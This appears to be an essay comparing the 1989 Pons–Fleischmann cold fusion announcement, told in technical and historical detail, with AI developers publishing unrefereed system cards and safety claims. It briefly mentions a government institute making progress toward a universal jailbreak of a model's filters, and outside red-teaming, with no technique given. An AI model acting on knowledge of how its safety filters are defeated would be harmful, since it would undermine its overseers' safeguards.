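# Announcement without peer review: the 1989 cold fusion press conference compared with AI developers' unrefereed reports

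## The argument from cold fusion to AI reports, and the terms it uses

Cold fusion is the supposed fusion of atomic nuclei at or near room temperature. The fusion known to occur in stars and bombs takes place at millions of degrees. Two chemists announced in 1989 that they had achieved cold fusion, and most scientists had rejected the claim by the end of that year. People still cite the episode as a warning against announcing a discovery to the press before other experts have examined it. Companies that build large AI models now publish most of what they learn about those models, including how dangerous they are, in their own unrefereed reports. The similarity suggests an argument for distrusting these reports, which draws on writing about cold fusion and writing about AI testing, two subjects rarely discussed together.

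At a University of Utah press conference in Salt Lake City on 23 March 1989, Stanley Pons, chair of the university's chemistry department, and Martin Fleischmann, an electrochemist at the University of Southampton in England, described a glass jar of heavy water (water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen) that held a palladium rod inside a coil of platinum wire. They claimed that running a current through it produced about four times the energy they put in, and that the source was fusion. Pons called the method "considerably simpler than conventional techniques" (Deseret News, *25 years ago a dream caught fire and died*). The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal had broken the story that day, according to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, and Dan Rather hailed the breakthrough on CBS that evening. No journal had yet published a paper on the experiment. Scientists rushed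 to copy it the next day, and the Los Angeles Times' *Excitement and Skepticism* (1989) quoted some who had only newspaper accounts to work from.

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and announced it on its website. Anthropic wrote that the model led on nearly every capability test it had run, and that it was "safe for general use" because filters would send risky requests, such as those about cyberattacks or biology, to a weaker model. A small group of approved users got Claude Mythos 5, a version with some filters lifted. Mythos 5 had also spent more than a week on largely autonomous genomics research. Anthropic reported that what it produced had outperformed a model recently published in *Science*, and intended to publish the work "in the coming months". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a separate document with the same date, contained the full safety tests.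 Two days later, when customers were already using Fable 5, Anthropic corrected several figures in the card that had carried the wrong model's name.

When cold fusion and the AI results were announced, the public heard a large claim mainly from the people who had most to gain from it. Any further similarity depends on what outsiders had examined by the time of each announcement, and examining a claim can mean several quite different things.

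### Ways of examining a claim

A *press-conference announcement* is a scientific claim that its authors make to the public before other experts have the paper or the data. They may make the claim in a blog post instead of at a press conference, and a manuscript may already exist. Robert Roe, chairman of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, stated in the record of an April hearing, *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (1989), that the Utah announcement came before any submission to a journal. Physics Today later reported a submission date of 11 March, twelve days before the press conference. The term fits either way, because other chemists could not read the paper on the day of the announcement.

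A *preprint* is a manuscript that its authors circulate before a journal has reviewed it. Readers can see the argument and object to it at once, though they may not see the data. The Utah manuscript became a sort of accidental preprint over the following weeks, when a copy leaked and scientists on several continents shared parts of it by telephone and fax.

*Peer review*, or refereeing, is the examination of a manuscript by outside experts under an editor who can demand changes or refuse publication. The editor's power to do so distinguishes refereeing from other expert reading. When John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, asked Pons and Fleischmann for more details about a shortened version of their paper, they replied that they were too busy and withdrew it. But an editor can keep a paper out of only one journal, and by then the claim had been on front pages around the world.

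Expert reading can also be useful without an editor. Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024), in *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, collected comments from 12 reviewers in six countries on OpenAI's account of GPT-4. They downloaded the document in March 2023 and published their review in January 2024. Despite the title, this was not peer review in the sense above, because OpenAI had already published the document and nobody could require it to respond to the comments.

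*Replication* means repeating an experiment from an adequate description of the original to see whether the result recurs. Some of the early attempts in 1989 barely met this definition. Researchers estimated the size of the cell from press photographs, and a Caltech group guessed one of the ingredients wrong. When such an attempt fails, the error may lie in either the original experiment or the copy.

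AI models vary in how far others can replicate tests on them. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, and so can repeat a test on the same model. Customers can use Fable 5 only through the services of Anthropic and its partners, and Anthropic temporarily suspended access after the launch. A *machine-checked proof*, at the other extreme, is a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and anyone can repeat the check by running the program that verifies every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newer models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning they put it into such a language, in 30 hours.

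In a *third-party assessment*, or audit, an outside body examines a developer's models, evidence or practices, often with confidential access. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a brief period to attack the model's filters. It made progress toward a "universal jailbreak", a technique that would defeat the filters in all cases. Anthropic disclosed this and launched the model anyway. Cold fusion also had outside assessors, but only after the announcement, when the US energy secretary appointed a panel of 20 members who visited six laboratories, including the one in Utah.

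These practices differ in who examines the claim, what access the examiners have, whether they do so before or after the public hears of it, and what power they have to stop or change it.

| Practice | Who examines | With what access | Before or after the public hears | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press-conference announcement | At first, nobody outside | Whatever the authors tell the public | After | None |
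| Preprint | Any expert who cares to read it | The manuscript, sometimes data or code | Usually after | None, beyond persuading the authors |
| Peer review | A few experts of an editor's choosing | The manuscript, plus whatever the editor can extract from the authors | Usually before | The editor can demand changes or refuse to publish |
| Replication | Researchers with the equipment or the model | A description of the work and their own results | Usually after | None over release, though failures can discredit the claim |
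| Third-party assessment | An outside body working with the developer or for a government | Sometimes confidential models, records and staff | Either | Whatever a contract or a law gives it, which may be only advice |

A real case can fit more than one row. In *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, the physicist David Goodstein describes how his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, who ran a small research group near Rome, thought in April 1989 that he had found a new variety of cold fusion. Scaramuzzi agreed to a press conference on condition that he could first give a technical seminar to his peers. He gave the seminar to a packed hall that same day, and the next morning he faced the press with a government minister on either side. Experts heard the claim before the press did, but only as a talk, with one night to think it over, and they could not have stopped the press conference.

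### What AI developers publish

A *technical report* is a developer's own account of a model, laid out like a scientific paper but published without peer review. Gallifant and colleagues later reviewed the GPT-4 technical report and noted that OpenAI had withheld the details of the training data.

A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, limits, risks and safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the card for Fable 5's successor is more than 200 pages long.

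In a *risk report*, a developer argues, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of danger. Anthropic publishes these reports separately from its system cards, and when it launched Fable 5, it referred readers to the latest one for more on its safeguards.

All three kinds of document mix claims about what a model can do with claims about whether it is safe. Capability claims often rest on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, reports that the new model scores 49.1% on a coding benchmark where Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%, and refers readers to the system card for the methods. Such scores can mislead. A score will be too high if the benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data, a problem researchers call *data contamination*. Sometimes the tasks also differ between companies,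 as they do for one cybersecurity benchmark, according to a footnote on the same page.

A *safety claim* is a statement that a model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards. Anthropic made one when it wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

How closely anyone should check such claims depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 had finished a Pokémon game using only the images on the screen, and a mistake about that would do hardly any harm. A mistake about the filters matters more, because criminals could get expert help with cyberattacks if the filters were weaker than Anthropic believed, and biologists lost a useful tool for no reason if they were stronger than necessary. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*, and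 the greater it is, the more evidence it is reasonable to ask for.

The *scrutiny gap* is the difference between the outside examination a claim received and the examination its importance warranted. The gap could be almost zero for the Pokémon result even if nobody outside checked it, and still be wide for a safety claim that several outside testers had examined.

### The argument in four premises

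Ladfllette, in *Scientists and the Media in Search of a Healthier Symbiosis*, observes that there were really two cold fusion controversies, a technical one about fusion and another about how scientists and journalists spread the news. The argument about AI has to do with the spreading of the news. It goes like this:

1. The Utah claim reached the public without adequate outside scrutiny.
2. That lack let a serious error spread and do damage.
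3. AI developers' reports reach the public with the same lack.
4. Refereeing would supply what is missing.

Conclusion: AI developers' reports deserve little trust until referees have examined them.

Premise 1 was a common complaint at the time. At the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing, Representative James Scheuer of New York spoke of a feeling that protecting future profits had mattered more than normal peer review. The university had reasons for what it did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research Prompts Fusion Debate* reported that news of the work had begun to leak and that the university withheld details to protect its patent position. Neither the complaint nor these reasons settle how much scrutiny would have been adequate or who had seen the work by 23 March. Those questions belong to the next section, "What was and was not checked in 1989".

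Premise 2 is harder to establish because it is about cause and effect. The energy department's panel estimated that American spending on the search for cold fusion was probably "tens of millions of dollars", but it is less clear that the missing review was to blame. The Christian Science Monitor's *Epitaph Written to Cold-Fusion Follies* complained of the announcement by press conference, but also of a greedy pursuit of patents and the anger of the skeptics. If referees had spent two months on the paper first, they might have missed the error. Or they might have passed the paper with reservations, and laboratories everywhere would still have dropped their other work to try the experiment, because cheap, unlimited energy was worth a few weeks of anybody's time. The next section also discusses the damage done in 1989, and "Cold fusion after 1989: research outside the refereed journals" covers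 the research that continued without mainstream review.

The comparison rests on premise 3, where "the same lack" has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is only that no referee examined the report before the public saw it, which is easy to show but does not prove much. The strong reading is that AI reports leave a scrutiny gap comparable to Utah's. A defender of the developers will point out that Fable 5 went through more than 1,000 hours of attacks in an outside bug bounty (a scheme that invites outsiders to find flaws), as well as testing by the British institute and others. For the newest models, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, among the contents of the system card. Pons and Fleischmann had no such outside testing to show on 23 March. A critic will answer that Anthropic engaged its own red-teamers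 (testers who play the attacker), that their attacks tested the filters but not most of the card's other claims, and that the public learned of the results from Anthropic. "How AI developers publish their findings" covers what outsiders get. The answer may well differ between a coding score and an assurance of safety, so "Capability claims that outsiders can check for themselves" and "Safety claims: where the comparison with a discovery fails" treat them separately.

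Premise 4 could be false even if the other three are true, because a report that lacks referees may need something other than refereeing. Gallifant and colleagues wanted more information about GPT-4's training data and better estimates of its uncertainty, which are ordinary requests for a referee to make. An academic who needs the publication will usually try to meet such requests, but a company that can post the report on its own website has much less reason to. Even a referee who gets an answer has only the manuscript to judge by. "What refereeing adds to an AI report, and what it misses" examines the premise, and "Outside assessors in place of referees" considers who else might assess the reports.

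The four premises also leave out a step. If true, they show that errors can get through when nobody referees a report, and that refereeing would help. The conclusion, "little trust", follows only if such errors are also frequent or serious enough to make disbelief the sensible starting point. Cold fusion is famous because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how often unrefereed claims do. Evidence on that has to come from the AI reports themselves.

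## What was and was not checked in 1989

Outsiders had seen some of Pons and Fleischmann's work twice before the public heard of it, once in a funding request and once in a short paper. The usual complaint that the two chemists skipped peer review is therefore not quite accurate. Whether those outsiders could have noticed what was wrong depended on what they were shown and whether they had the right expertise.

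### From the grant proposal to the press conference

Pons and Fleischmann spent about $100,000 of their own money on the early experiments, and in 1988 they asked the US Department of Energy to fund a larger series. That September the department chose five reviewers for the proposal, according to Krivit (2006) in *The Cold Fusion Story*. One was Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University who was also looking for fusion in metals, though he was counting neutrons and claimed no useful heat. Physics Today reported that the department was ready to award $322,000 over 18 months but was slow to pay, and that Pons and Fleischmann got $1.2 million from the Office of Naval Research instead.

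Jones proposed a collaboration in December, but it never happened. In February the chemists learned that he was going to present his results to the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 4 May, and they asked him to wait until they had their own paper. As Jones understood it, the two teams then agreed to mail their manuscripts to *Nature* together from the Salt Lake City airport on 24 March. But Pons and Fleischmann had already sent a longer paper to the *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry*, and the university held the press conference on 23 March to establish priority for its patents. Jones considered the agreement broken and mailed his own paper the next day.

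Goodstein thinks the chemists were afraid of being scooped and that their administration encouraged them. Krivit goes further and treats the press conference as a response to the conflict with Jones, with no scientific purpose. If either is right, it is odd to blame a lack of peer review. Jones had refereed the chemists' proposal confidentially. He was well placed to judge it and, for the same reason, was their nearest competitor. The rivalry that followed brought the announcement forward.

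The short paper had also got further by the press conference than the complaint about skipped peer review suggests. Fleischmann and Pons's *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (1989) was received on 13 March and revised on 22 March, according to the dates the journal printed. Fleischmann and Pons heard on 22 March, the day before the press conference, that the journal, an established one in their own field, had accepted it. Nine days is very quick, even for a "preliminary note", and the dates don't show who read the manuscript or what changes they wanted.

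### The cell and its excess heat

Each experiment used a vacuum-walled flask of heavy water, kept in a water bath at about 30 °C. A lithium compound dissolved in the heavy water allowed it to carry current. The current split the heavy water into oxygen and deuterium, and a palladium rod, which served as the cathode (negative electrode), absorbed deuterium. Pons and Fleischmann hoped the metal would pack the deuterium nuclei so tightly that some would fuse.

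The flask also served as a calorimeter, an instrument for measuring heat. It lost heat to the surrounding bath at a rate that depended on the temperature difference between them, so the authors could calibrate it with an electric heater of known power and then calculate the heat output from temperature readings. For most of a run, the energy leaving the cell matched the energy going in. In some runs, though, the cell's temperature jumped from about 30 °C to about 50 °C with no change in the electrical input, and stayed there for two days or more.

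"Excess heat" is the heat that leaves the cell minus the heat that the current should have produced:

excess power = *k* (*T*cell − *T*bath) − *I* (*V* − 1.54)

Here *k* is the calibrated heat loss per degree, *I* the current and *V* the voltage. The 1.54 volts correct for the energy that goes into splitting the water and leaves with the gases.

A cell that draws 0.8 amperes at 5 volts uses 4 watts. The deuterium and oxygen it produces should carry off about 1.2 watts and leave 2.8 watts of heat, so a reading of 3.3 watts means an excess of half a watt. But the same reading would result if about 40 percent of the gases recombined inside the flask, releasing their energy as heat. To check for this, Fleischmann and Pons tracked how much heavy water they had to add to keep the cells full, and the amount matched what they would need if all the gas had escaped. The energy department's panel, in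 the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), was still uneasy, because in most of the laboratories that claimed excess heat, the excess was smaller than the correction for energy carried off by the gases.

Some of the most impressive numbers were calculated rather than measured. The note gives 26.8 watts of excess heat for its thickest rod, 10 centimeters long, but the Utah group had run a rod 1.25 centimeters long and multiplied the result by eight. The group's highest percentages were projections for a cell that would run at only half a volt. Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989) recounts that a group at Caltech worked backward from the published tables to the raw data and concluded that all the really big heat outputs came from calculation. The panel lists the Utah group's reported excess as 5 to 111 percent, but Pons had told reporters that the palladium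 gave out about four and a half times what they put in.

If a cell with ordinary water also ran hot, the cause could hardly be the fusion of deuterium. Testing this requires only a second flask, but the panel's table of heat experiments lists the Utah group's controls as "none". The note does describe one blank run with a platinum cathode, which was for the tritium measurements rather than the heat. According to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history of the episode co-written by researchers in the field, John Maddox made the missing controls one of his main complaints in a *Nature* editorial on 27 April.

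### The missing neutrons

A physicist could test the claim without any equipment. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always do one of two things, about equally often. They make helium-3 and a neutron and release 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV), or they make tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and a proton, and release 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, which is 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt of fusion heat requires

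1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second.

Half of them produce a neutron, which makes roughly 10¹² neutrons a second for every watt.

Fleischmann and Pons reported about 4 × 10⁴ neutrons a second from a rod that, by their own table, gave off 1.75 watts of excess heat under the same conditions. Ordinary fusion at that power would have produced 1.5 × 10¹² neutrons a second, nearly forty million times as many. The panel put the shortfall at a factor of a billion, which is closer to what the 26.8-watt figure would imply. A nuclear physicist whom Goodstein met on the evening of the press conference said of the claim, "If it were true, they'd both be dead." At Caltech, the physicist Charles Barnes realized that nobody had taken precautions in case the experiment worked only when he saw his colleagues lower their first cell into a neutron detector.

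Fleischmann and Pons included this calculation in their paper, so a referee would not have caught an omission by doing it. They wrote that the heat would require between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ reactions a second, saw that they had nothing close to that rate, and concluded that most of the energy came from "an hitherto unknown nuclear process or processes". The dispute was over which measurement to doubt. Physicists trusted a half-century of results on deuterium fusion and suspected the calorimetry, which Fleischmann, one of the leading electrochemists of his day, trusted.

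The Energy Research Advisory Board panel considered whether fusion inside a metal could occur without producing neutrons. Even if every fusion made tritium, the fast tritium nuclei would hit other deuterium in the cell and produce about 10⁸ neutrons a second per watt. A third reaction makes helium-4 and no neutron, but it is normally some ten million times rarer than the others and gives off a powerful gamma ray that nobody had seen. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, by a researcher in the field, suggests that the metal's lattice might absorb the energy instead. That would explain the missing radiation, but the reaction would still make helium, and none of the laboratories that had examined electrodes from these cells by November 1989 had reported any.

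### The gamma-ray peak

Fleischmann and Pons had one more piece of nuclear evidence, which was wrong. Neutrons from the cell should slow down in the surrounding water until hydrogen nuclei capture them, and each capture gives off a 2.2 MeV gamma ray. The pair put a sodium iodide crystal, which turns gamma rays into measurable flashes of light, above the bath and published a graph with a peak at about that energy.

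A gamma ray that leaves all its energy in the crystal adds to the peak. Many others bounce off an electron and escape, leaving only part of their energy. A head-on collision leaves the most, which for a gamma ray of energy *E* is 2*E*² ÷ (0.511 + 2*E*), with energies in MeV. For 2.2 MeV this is about 2.0 MeV. A genuine signal should therefore have both a peak at 2.2 MeV and a broad shelf of lower readings that drops off sharply near 2.0 MeV, a drop physicists call the Compton edge.

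Scientists at MIT pointed out that the Utah graph had no Compton edge and that its peak was half as wide as the narrowest peak such a detector could produce. For comparison, they measured the spectrum from a neutron source in water. Their spectrum included the peaks of natural background radiation, which allow a reader to check the energy scale.

The gamma-ray peak had also moved. It stood at about 2.5 MeV in the manuscript as first submitted, according to the Breakthrough Institute. Someone at a seminar then told Fleischmann that this was the wrong energy, and the published version put the peak at 2.2 MeV without explanation. When the MIT critique appeared, the chemists published a fuller spectrum in *Nature* with the peak back at 2.5 MeV and blamed the 2.2 figure on a scaling formula. The MIT group replied that the peak was more likely at 2.8 MeV and came from the instrument. The energy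 department's panel also concluded that the signal was an artifact of the apparatus. Fleischmann later called the gamma-ray work "rubbish".

The journal printed a list of corrections later in 1989. Among them were these:

| Item in the note | As first printed | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Fleischmann and Pons | Fleischmann, Pons and Marvin Hawkins |
| Energy of the gamma ray from neutron capture | 2.5 MeV | 2.225 MeV |
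| Top of the scale on the gamma-ray graph | 25,000 counts | 1,000 counts |
| Time spent collecting that graph | 48 hours | 10 hours |
| Highest projected heat output, as a share of break-even | 1,224% | 308% |

If the journal did send the note to referees, they were presumably electrochemists, who had no particular reason to know what a sodium iodide spectrum looks like. Someone in a seminar audience noticed that the peak was at the wrong energy, and nuclear physicists noticed that the Compton edge was missing within weeks of seeing the graph.

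### What happened at *Nature*

The *Nature* submission went differently, and accounts of it conflict. Physics Today reported that Pons and Fleischmann were too busy to supply the details Maddox wanted, and withdrew the paper. In Deseret News' *Pons and Fleischmann Lash Out at Journal*, the two said that they had sent a paper within the journal's 1,000-word limit on 23 March, and that after the longer note came out, *Nature* gave them three days to turn it into something substantially new. Pons said that they had no time to write 3,000 fresh words and that the journal had "forced us to withdraw it by deadlining us". They also said that they had answered every referee, that *Nature* had acknowledged the answers on 13 April, and that one referee later told them he had never received any. In Time's *Fusion Illusion?*, Fleischmann claimed to have sent 19 new pages. Lindley, an associate editor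 at the journal, does not mention a withdrawal in *Role of the press in cold fusion saga*, and writes that *Nature* decided to publish Jones's paper and not Pons and Fleischmann's.

These accounts differ, but they are all consistent with the referees having questions and the paper never appearing. If an editor will not print a paper until he is satisfied, and the authors withdraw it before then, each side can describe the outcome as its own decision. Whether the referees ever received the replies is still disputed.

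*Nature* published Jones's paper on 27 April. He claimed far less energy than Pons and Fleischmann did, and later compared his output to a dollar and theirs to the national debt. More sensitive experiments over the following months found no neutrons, and set limits well below the rate he had reported. *Nature*'s refereeing had kept out Pons and Fleischmann's claim, which did not hold up, but it had let in Jones's smaller claim, which most later experiments also failed to support.

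Premise 1 of the argument still holds but needs rewording, because some people outside the project had examined the work by 23 March. Five reviewers had seen a proposal, and a journal had accepted a paper. But nobody who understood both the heat data and the radiation data had examined them together. Such an examination was the least one could ask for a claim to have solved the world's energy problem, so the scrutiny gap was still wide.

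### Five weeks in the spring

The preprint was circulating by the end of March. Horne (1989), in the physics department at Princeton, posted a summary of it to an online discussion group on the 31st. The note appeared on 10 April, and confirmations began almost at once. A group at Texas A&M announced 20 to 80 percent excess heat, and one at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons. The Georgia Tech group withdrew its claim three days later, after finding that its detector gave false readings when it got warm. The Texas A&M group did not retract its first result until 19 June, when members of the energy department's panel visited.

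The most encouraging outside support had not yet been overturned when Pons and Fleischmann testified before the House committee on 26 April. Chase Peterson, the president of the University of Utah, suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million to a $100 million cold fusion institute. Members of a House subcommittee had already agreed to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, but the full committee later refused.

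The hearing also changed the plans of the critics at Caltech, who had meant to publish a refereed paper before announcing their results. According to Engineering & Science, their leader, the chemist Nathan Lewis, gave up on that plan after staying up to watch a tape of the six hours of testimony. He spoke instead at the American Physical Society meeting in Baltimore on 1 May. His colleagues finished the last measurements in California that morning and faxed them to his hotel, where he copied them onto transparencies.

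Lewis told the physicists that the temperature varied within a copy of the Utah cell, which relied on gas bubbles to stir the liquid. He said a small error in temperature became a large error in heat. His colleagues had looked for neutrons with a detector about 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's and found none. Steven Koonin, a Caltech theorist, spoke of the "incompetence and perhaps delusion" of the two chemists. Eight of the nine leading speakers at the meeting declared the Utah claim dead.

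Like the press conference, the talks that turned most physicists against cold fusion were not refereed. They were persuasive because Lewis explained step by step where the extra heat might have come from, to an audience that could follow him and ask questions. Physicists were right to trust him, which counts against taking 1989 as proof that scientists should distrust any work that has not been through a journal.

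### Copying an experiment without a recipe

By early May scores of research groups had results, and Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* (1989) reported that negative results outnumbered positive ones. In the panel's final count of published and submitted papers, five groups reported excess heat and 13 did not. Unpublished reports were more evenly split, with 11 for excess heat and 13 against. Some of the negative experiments were long. Sandia National Laboratories ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days without detecting excess heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a summary of the national laboratories' results for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989).

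Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the failed attempts were not replications, because the April note gave vague instructions or none on how to prepare the palladium, load it with deuterium and calibrate the cell, or on what controls to run. Caltech's experience supports this. On 19 April the group there heard a rumor that the palladium had to be cast, so they persuaded a geologist to open his furnace that night and melted palladium until about three in the morning. It later turned out that Pons and Fleischmann had used ordinary extruded wire.

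The objection is also statistical. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher, recalls Pons and Fleischmann saying in 1989 that only 10 to 20 percent of their cathodes gave excess heat, while MIT's well-known negative result came from a single cathode. At those rates, a single cathode would show no excess heat 80 to 90 percent of the time even if the effect were real, so one failure is weak evidence against it. A laboratory would have to test 29 cathodes at the lower rate, or 14 at the higher, for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

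Taken together, though, the laboratories with negative results did test enough cells. Caltech, Harwell in England, the Free University of Berlin and EG&G Idaho had at least 45 or so cells among them that showed no excess heat. If one cathode in ten worked, the chance of that many failures in a row would be under 1 percent. This assumes that the cells were similar enough to Utah's to count, which the objectors deny, so the calculation alone can't settle the matter.

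Other evidence does not depend on the missing recipe. The Energy Research Advisory Board panel noted that several groups with positive results had sent complete cells or materials to other laboratories, and that in most cases the heat failed to appear there. A University of Utah team led by the physicist Michael Salamon took its detectors into Pons's laboratory. While several of his cells were running, it monitored for neutrons for 67 hours and for gamma rays for more than 800, and found neither. A believer can answer that those cells may not have been producing heat at the time. In any case, the mismatch between heat and neutrons was in Fleischmann and Pons's own numbers, so it did not depend on whether anyone else could reproduce their results.

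Premise 2 therefore looks weaker. Publicity did help a mistaken claim to spread, and the panel worked with an estimate that this cost $30 million in the United States and $40 million worldwide. But publicity also brought in the nuclear physicists, the sensitive detectors and the five weeks of intensive checking that exposed the mistake. Much of the waste came from the lack of detail, because laboratories that could have tested the claim in April spent the month guessing at the details.

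### The Department of Energy's verdict

The energy secretary, James Watkins, asked for a review on 24 April, and the panel, which included Koonin, met and visited laboratories from May to October. A July draft called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, and the final report in November used the same phrase.

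The Energy Research Advisory Board report is more careful than its reputation suggests. Its members wrote that the heat experiments "do not present convincing evidence that useful sources of energy will result", and that nothing so far tied the reported heat to a nuclear process. They recommended against special funding or research centers, but were sympathetic to "modest support for carefully focused and cooperative experiments". They had seen calibration problems in every positive study they could examine in detail, and on their visits they never found a cell that its owners claimed was producing excess heat at the time. But they admitted that they could not explain some reports of sudden bursts of heat by calibration errors alone.

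The report also has a preamble, because Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist who had just won a Nobel Prize and was one of the panel's two chairmen, offered to resign at the last meeting unless the panel included one. Messinger and colleagues take this account from the memoir of the other chairman, John Huizenga. In the preamble, Ramsey conceded that "even a single short but valid cold fusion period would be revolutionary". He added that proponents could always blame a failed experiment on unknown conditions, so nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims were proved or disproved. The other members kept their own final conclusion that room-temperature fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions over the previous fifty years. Ramsey told Physics Today that the panel had chosen the word "persuasive" deliberately: "That's not to say it's untrue."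 Some researchers still think science dismissed the field too fast, a charge the next section covers along with the field's later isolation.

### If the authors had waited

Pons and Fleischmann's paper came out 18 days after their press conference. If they had said nothing until then, readers would have found the same heat figures, the same false gamma-ray peak and still no mention of tests with ordinary water. The peak might still have been at 2.5 MeV if no seminar audience had seen it first. The headlines would have been much the same, and could have added that a scientific journal had published the discovery. The one clear gain is that laboratories would have had the paper from the first day and avoided some guesswork, such as Caltech's first attempts with the wrong electrolyte.

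*Nature* would probably have done more to check the claim. Its referees asked for more information when the claim was already famous, and there is no reason to think they would have asked for less if it had not been announced. Without a patent race and a crowded lecture schedule, Fleischmann and Pons might have found time to answer. They might equally have taken the paper elsewhere, since they already had a journal willing to print it.

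The biggest change would have come from waiting for a full account. *Calorimetry of the palladium-deuterium-heavy water system* (1990), by Fleischmann, Pons and colleagues, reached the journal on 21 December 1989 and was revised on 28 March 1990, a year and five days after the press conference. It described the heat measurements in detail and left out nuclear measurements. A paper like that, with no earlier announcement, would have given electrochemists some puzzling heat to explain, and a congressional hearing on it seems very unlikely. But Fleischmann and his colleagues wrote it after a year of public criticism, and we cannot know whether they would have dropped the neutrons and gamma rays without that criticism. They would also have had to wait while Jones went to Baltimore in May with his own results, and nobody involved seems to have been willing to do that.

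As a simpler remedy, the university could have handed out a full description of the cell and the raw temperature records at the March press conference. Physicists would still have objected that evening to the missing neutrons, but the Caltech chemists would not have had to work out the size of the flask by comparing it with Pons's finger in a newspaper photograph.

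## Cold fusion after 1989: research outside the refereed journals

Pons and Fleischmann's claim became famous before anyone had examined it properly, and then scores of laboratories examined it at once. Many later cold fusion experiments were more careful than the original, but because of the field's reputation, few outside scientists looked at them for decades.

American government agencies soon stopped funding cold fusion, but research continued with money from the electric power industry's research institute, the Italian energy agency ENEA, Toyota and the Japanese trade ministry. In December 1993, about 250 scientists met in Maui, Hawaii, for the Fourth International Conference on Cold Fusion and presented more than 150 papers. Pons and Fleischmann came from a laboratory in Nice that a Toyota subsidiary had built for them. Goodstein wrote the next year that the meeting only looked like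 an ordinary scientific conference.

### How the field lost its critics

In Goodstein's account, journals almost never published papers on cold fusion, so the authors got none of the criticism that referees normally provide. Cold fusion researchers also tended to accept one another's results at face value, because they felt besieged and criticizing a colleague's experiment could give outsiders another argument against the field. Cranks flourished because nobody challenged them. Their presence hurt the whole field's reputation and made it even harder for serious researchers to get a hearing.

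Goodstein also noticed that in the spring of 1989, laboratories that seemed to get a positive result held press conferences, while most of those that failed quietly moved on to other work. The people who kept working on cold fusion were therefore likely to be those who thought they had seen a positive result.

Messinger and colleagues cite Julian Schwinger's experience as an example of how journals treated cold fusion. Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, sent *Physical Review Letters* a paper in August 1989 proposing a hypothesis about cold fusion and experiments to test it. By his account, the anonymous reviewers complained that he had not proved his assumptions, and their contempt led him to resign from the American Physical Society. The main preprint server for physics also refused cold fusion papers for many years, so authors could not easily reach mainstream readers even by bypassing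 peer review.

Hopes of getting rich also discouraged researchers from sharing results. Michael McKubre, a leading experimenter in the field, wrote that colleagues with strong positive results were very reluctant to disclose them, and he admitted to keeping secrets himself. Cold fusion researchers complained, with some reason, that outsiders had tested the claim with poor copies of the Utah cell, but in 2008 McKubre knew of only one group in the field that had tried to copy the original experiment exactly. That group, made up of engineers, reported in 1996 excess heat of up to 5 percent in cells below 70 °C and up to 150 percent at boiling.

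### The seminar in Rome

Goodstein illustrates the outsiders' side of the problem with his friend Scaramuzzi, the physicist who had faced the Italian press between two government ministers. Scaramuzzi's group had put titanium shavings in pressurized deuterium gas, warmed and cooled them, and twice detected bursts of neutrons. Visiting experts blamed the bursts on humidity, temperature changes or surges in the laboratory's unreliable power supply.

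In response to the criticism, the group bought a neutron detector essentially identical to Caltech's and installed it in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain, where the rock stops nearly all the neutrons that cosmic rays produce. They still saw neutrons, but only now and then. In 1992 and 1993 they also ran an electrolysis cell that produced a few watts of excess heat for tens of hours at a time. The heat appeared at random with heavy water, but never with ordinary water.

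In December 1993 the physics faculty of the University of Rome invited Scaramuzzi to report on the Maui conference, which Goodstein considered a daring thing for them to do. Scaramuzzi had answers to the main objections that Nathan Lewis of Caltech had raised in 1989:

| Objection to the Utah work | Answer that Scaramuzzi reported |
|---|---|
| The thermometer may have been in a hot spot | His group's cell averaged the temperature over its whole volume, and other groups had added stirrers |
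| The cell may have stored chemical energy for days and then released it | In some careful experiments, the energy that went in during the quiet periods was tiny compared with the heat that came out |
| There were no controls with ordinary water | Many groups had now run them and found no excess heat, though some others had found it |

He also suggested why the experiment usually failed. Palladium readily absorbs about 0.6 or 0.7 deuterium atoms for each of its own atoms, but reaching 0.85 is hard. American and Japanese groups reported that they never saw excess heat below that ratio and nearly always saw it above.

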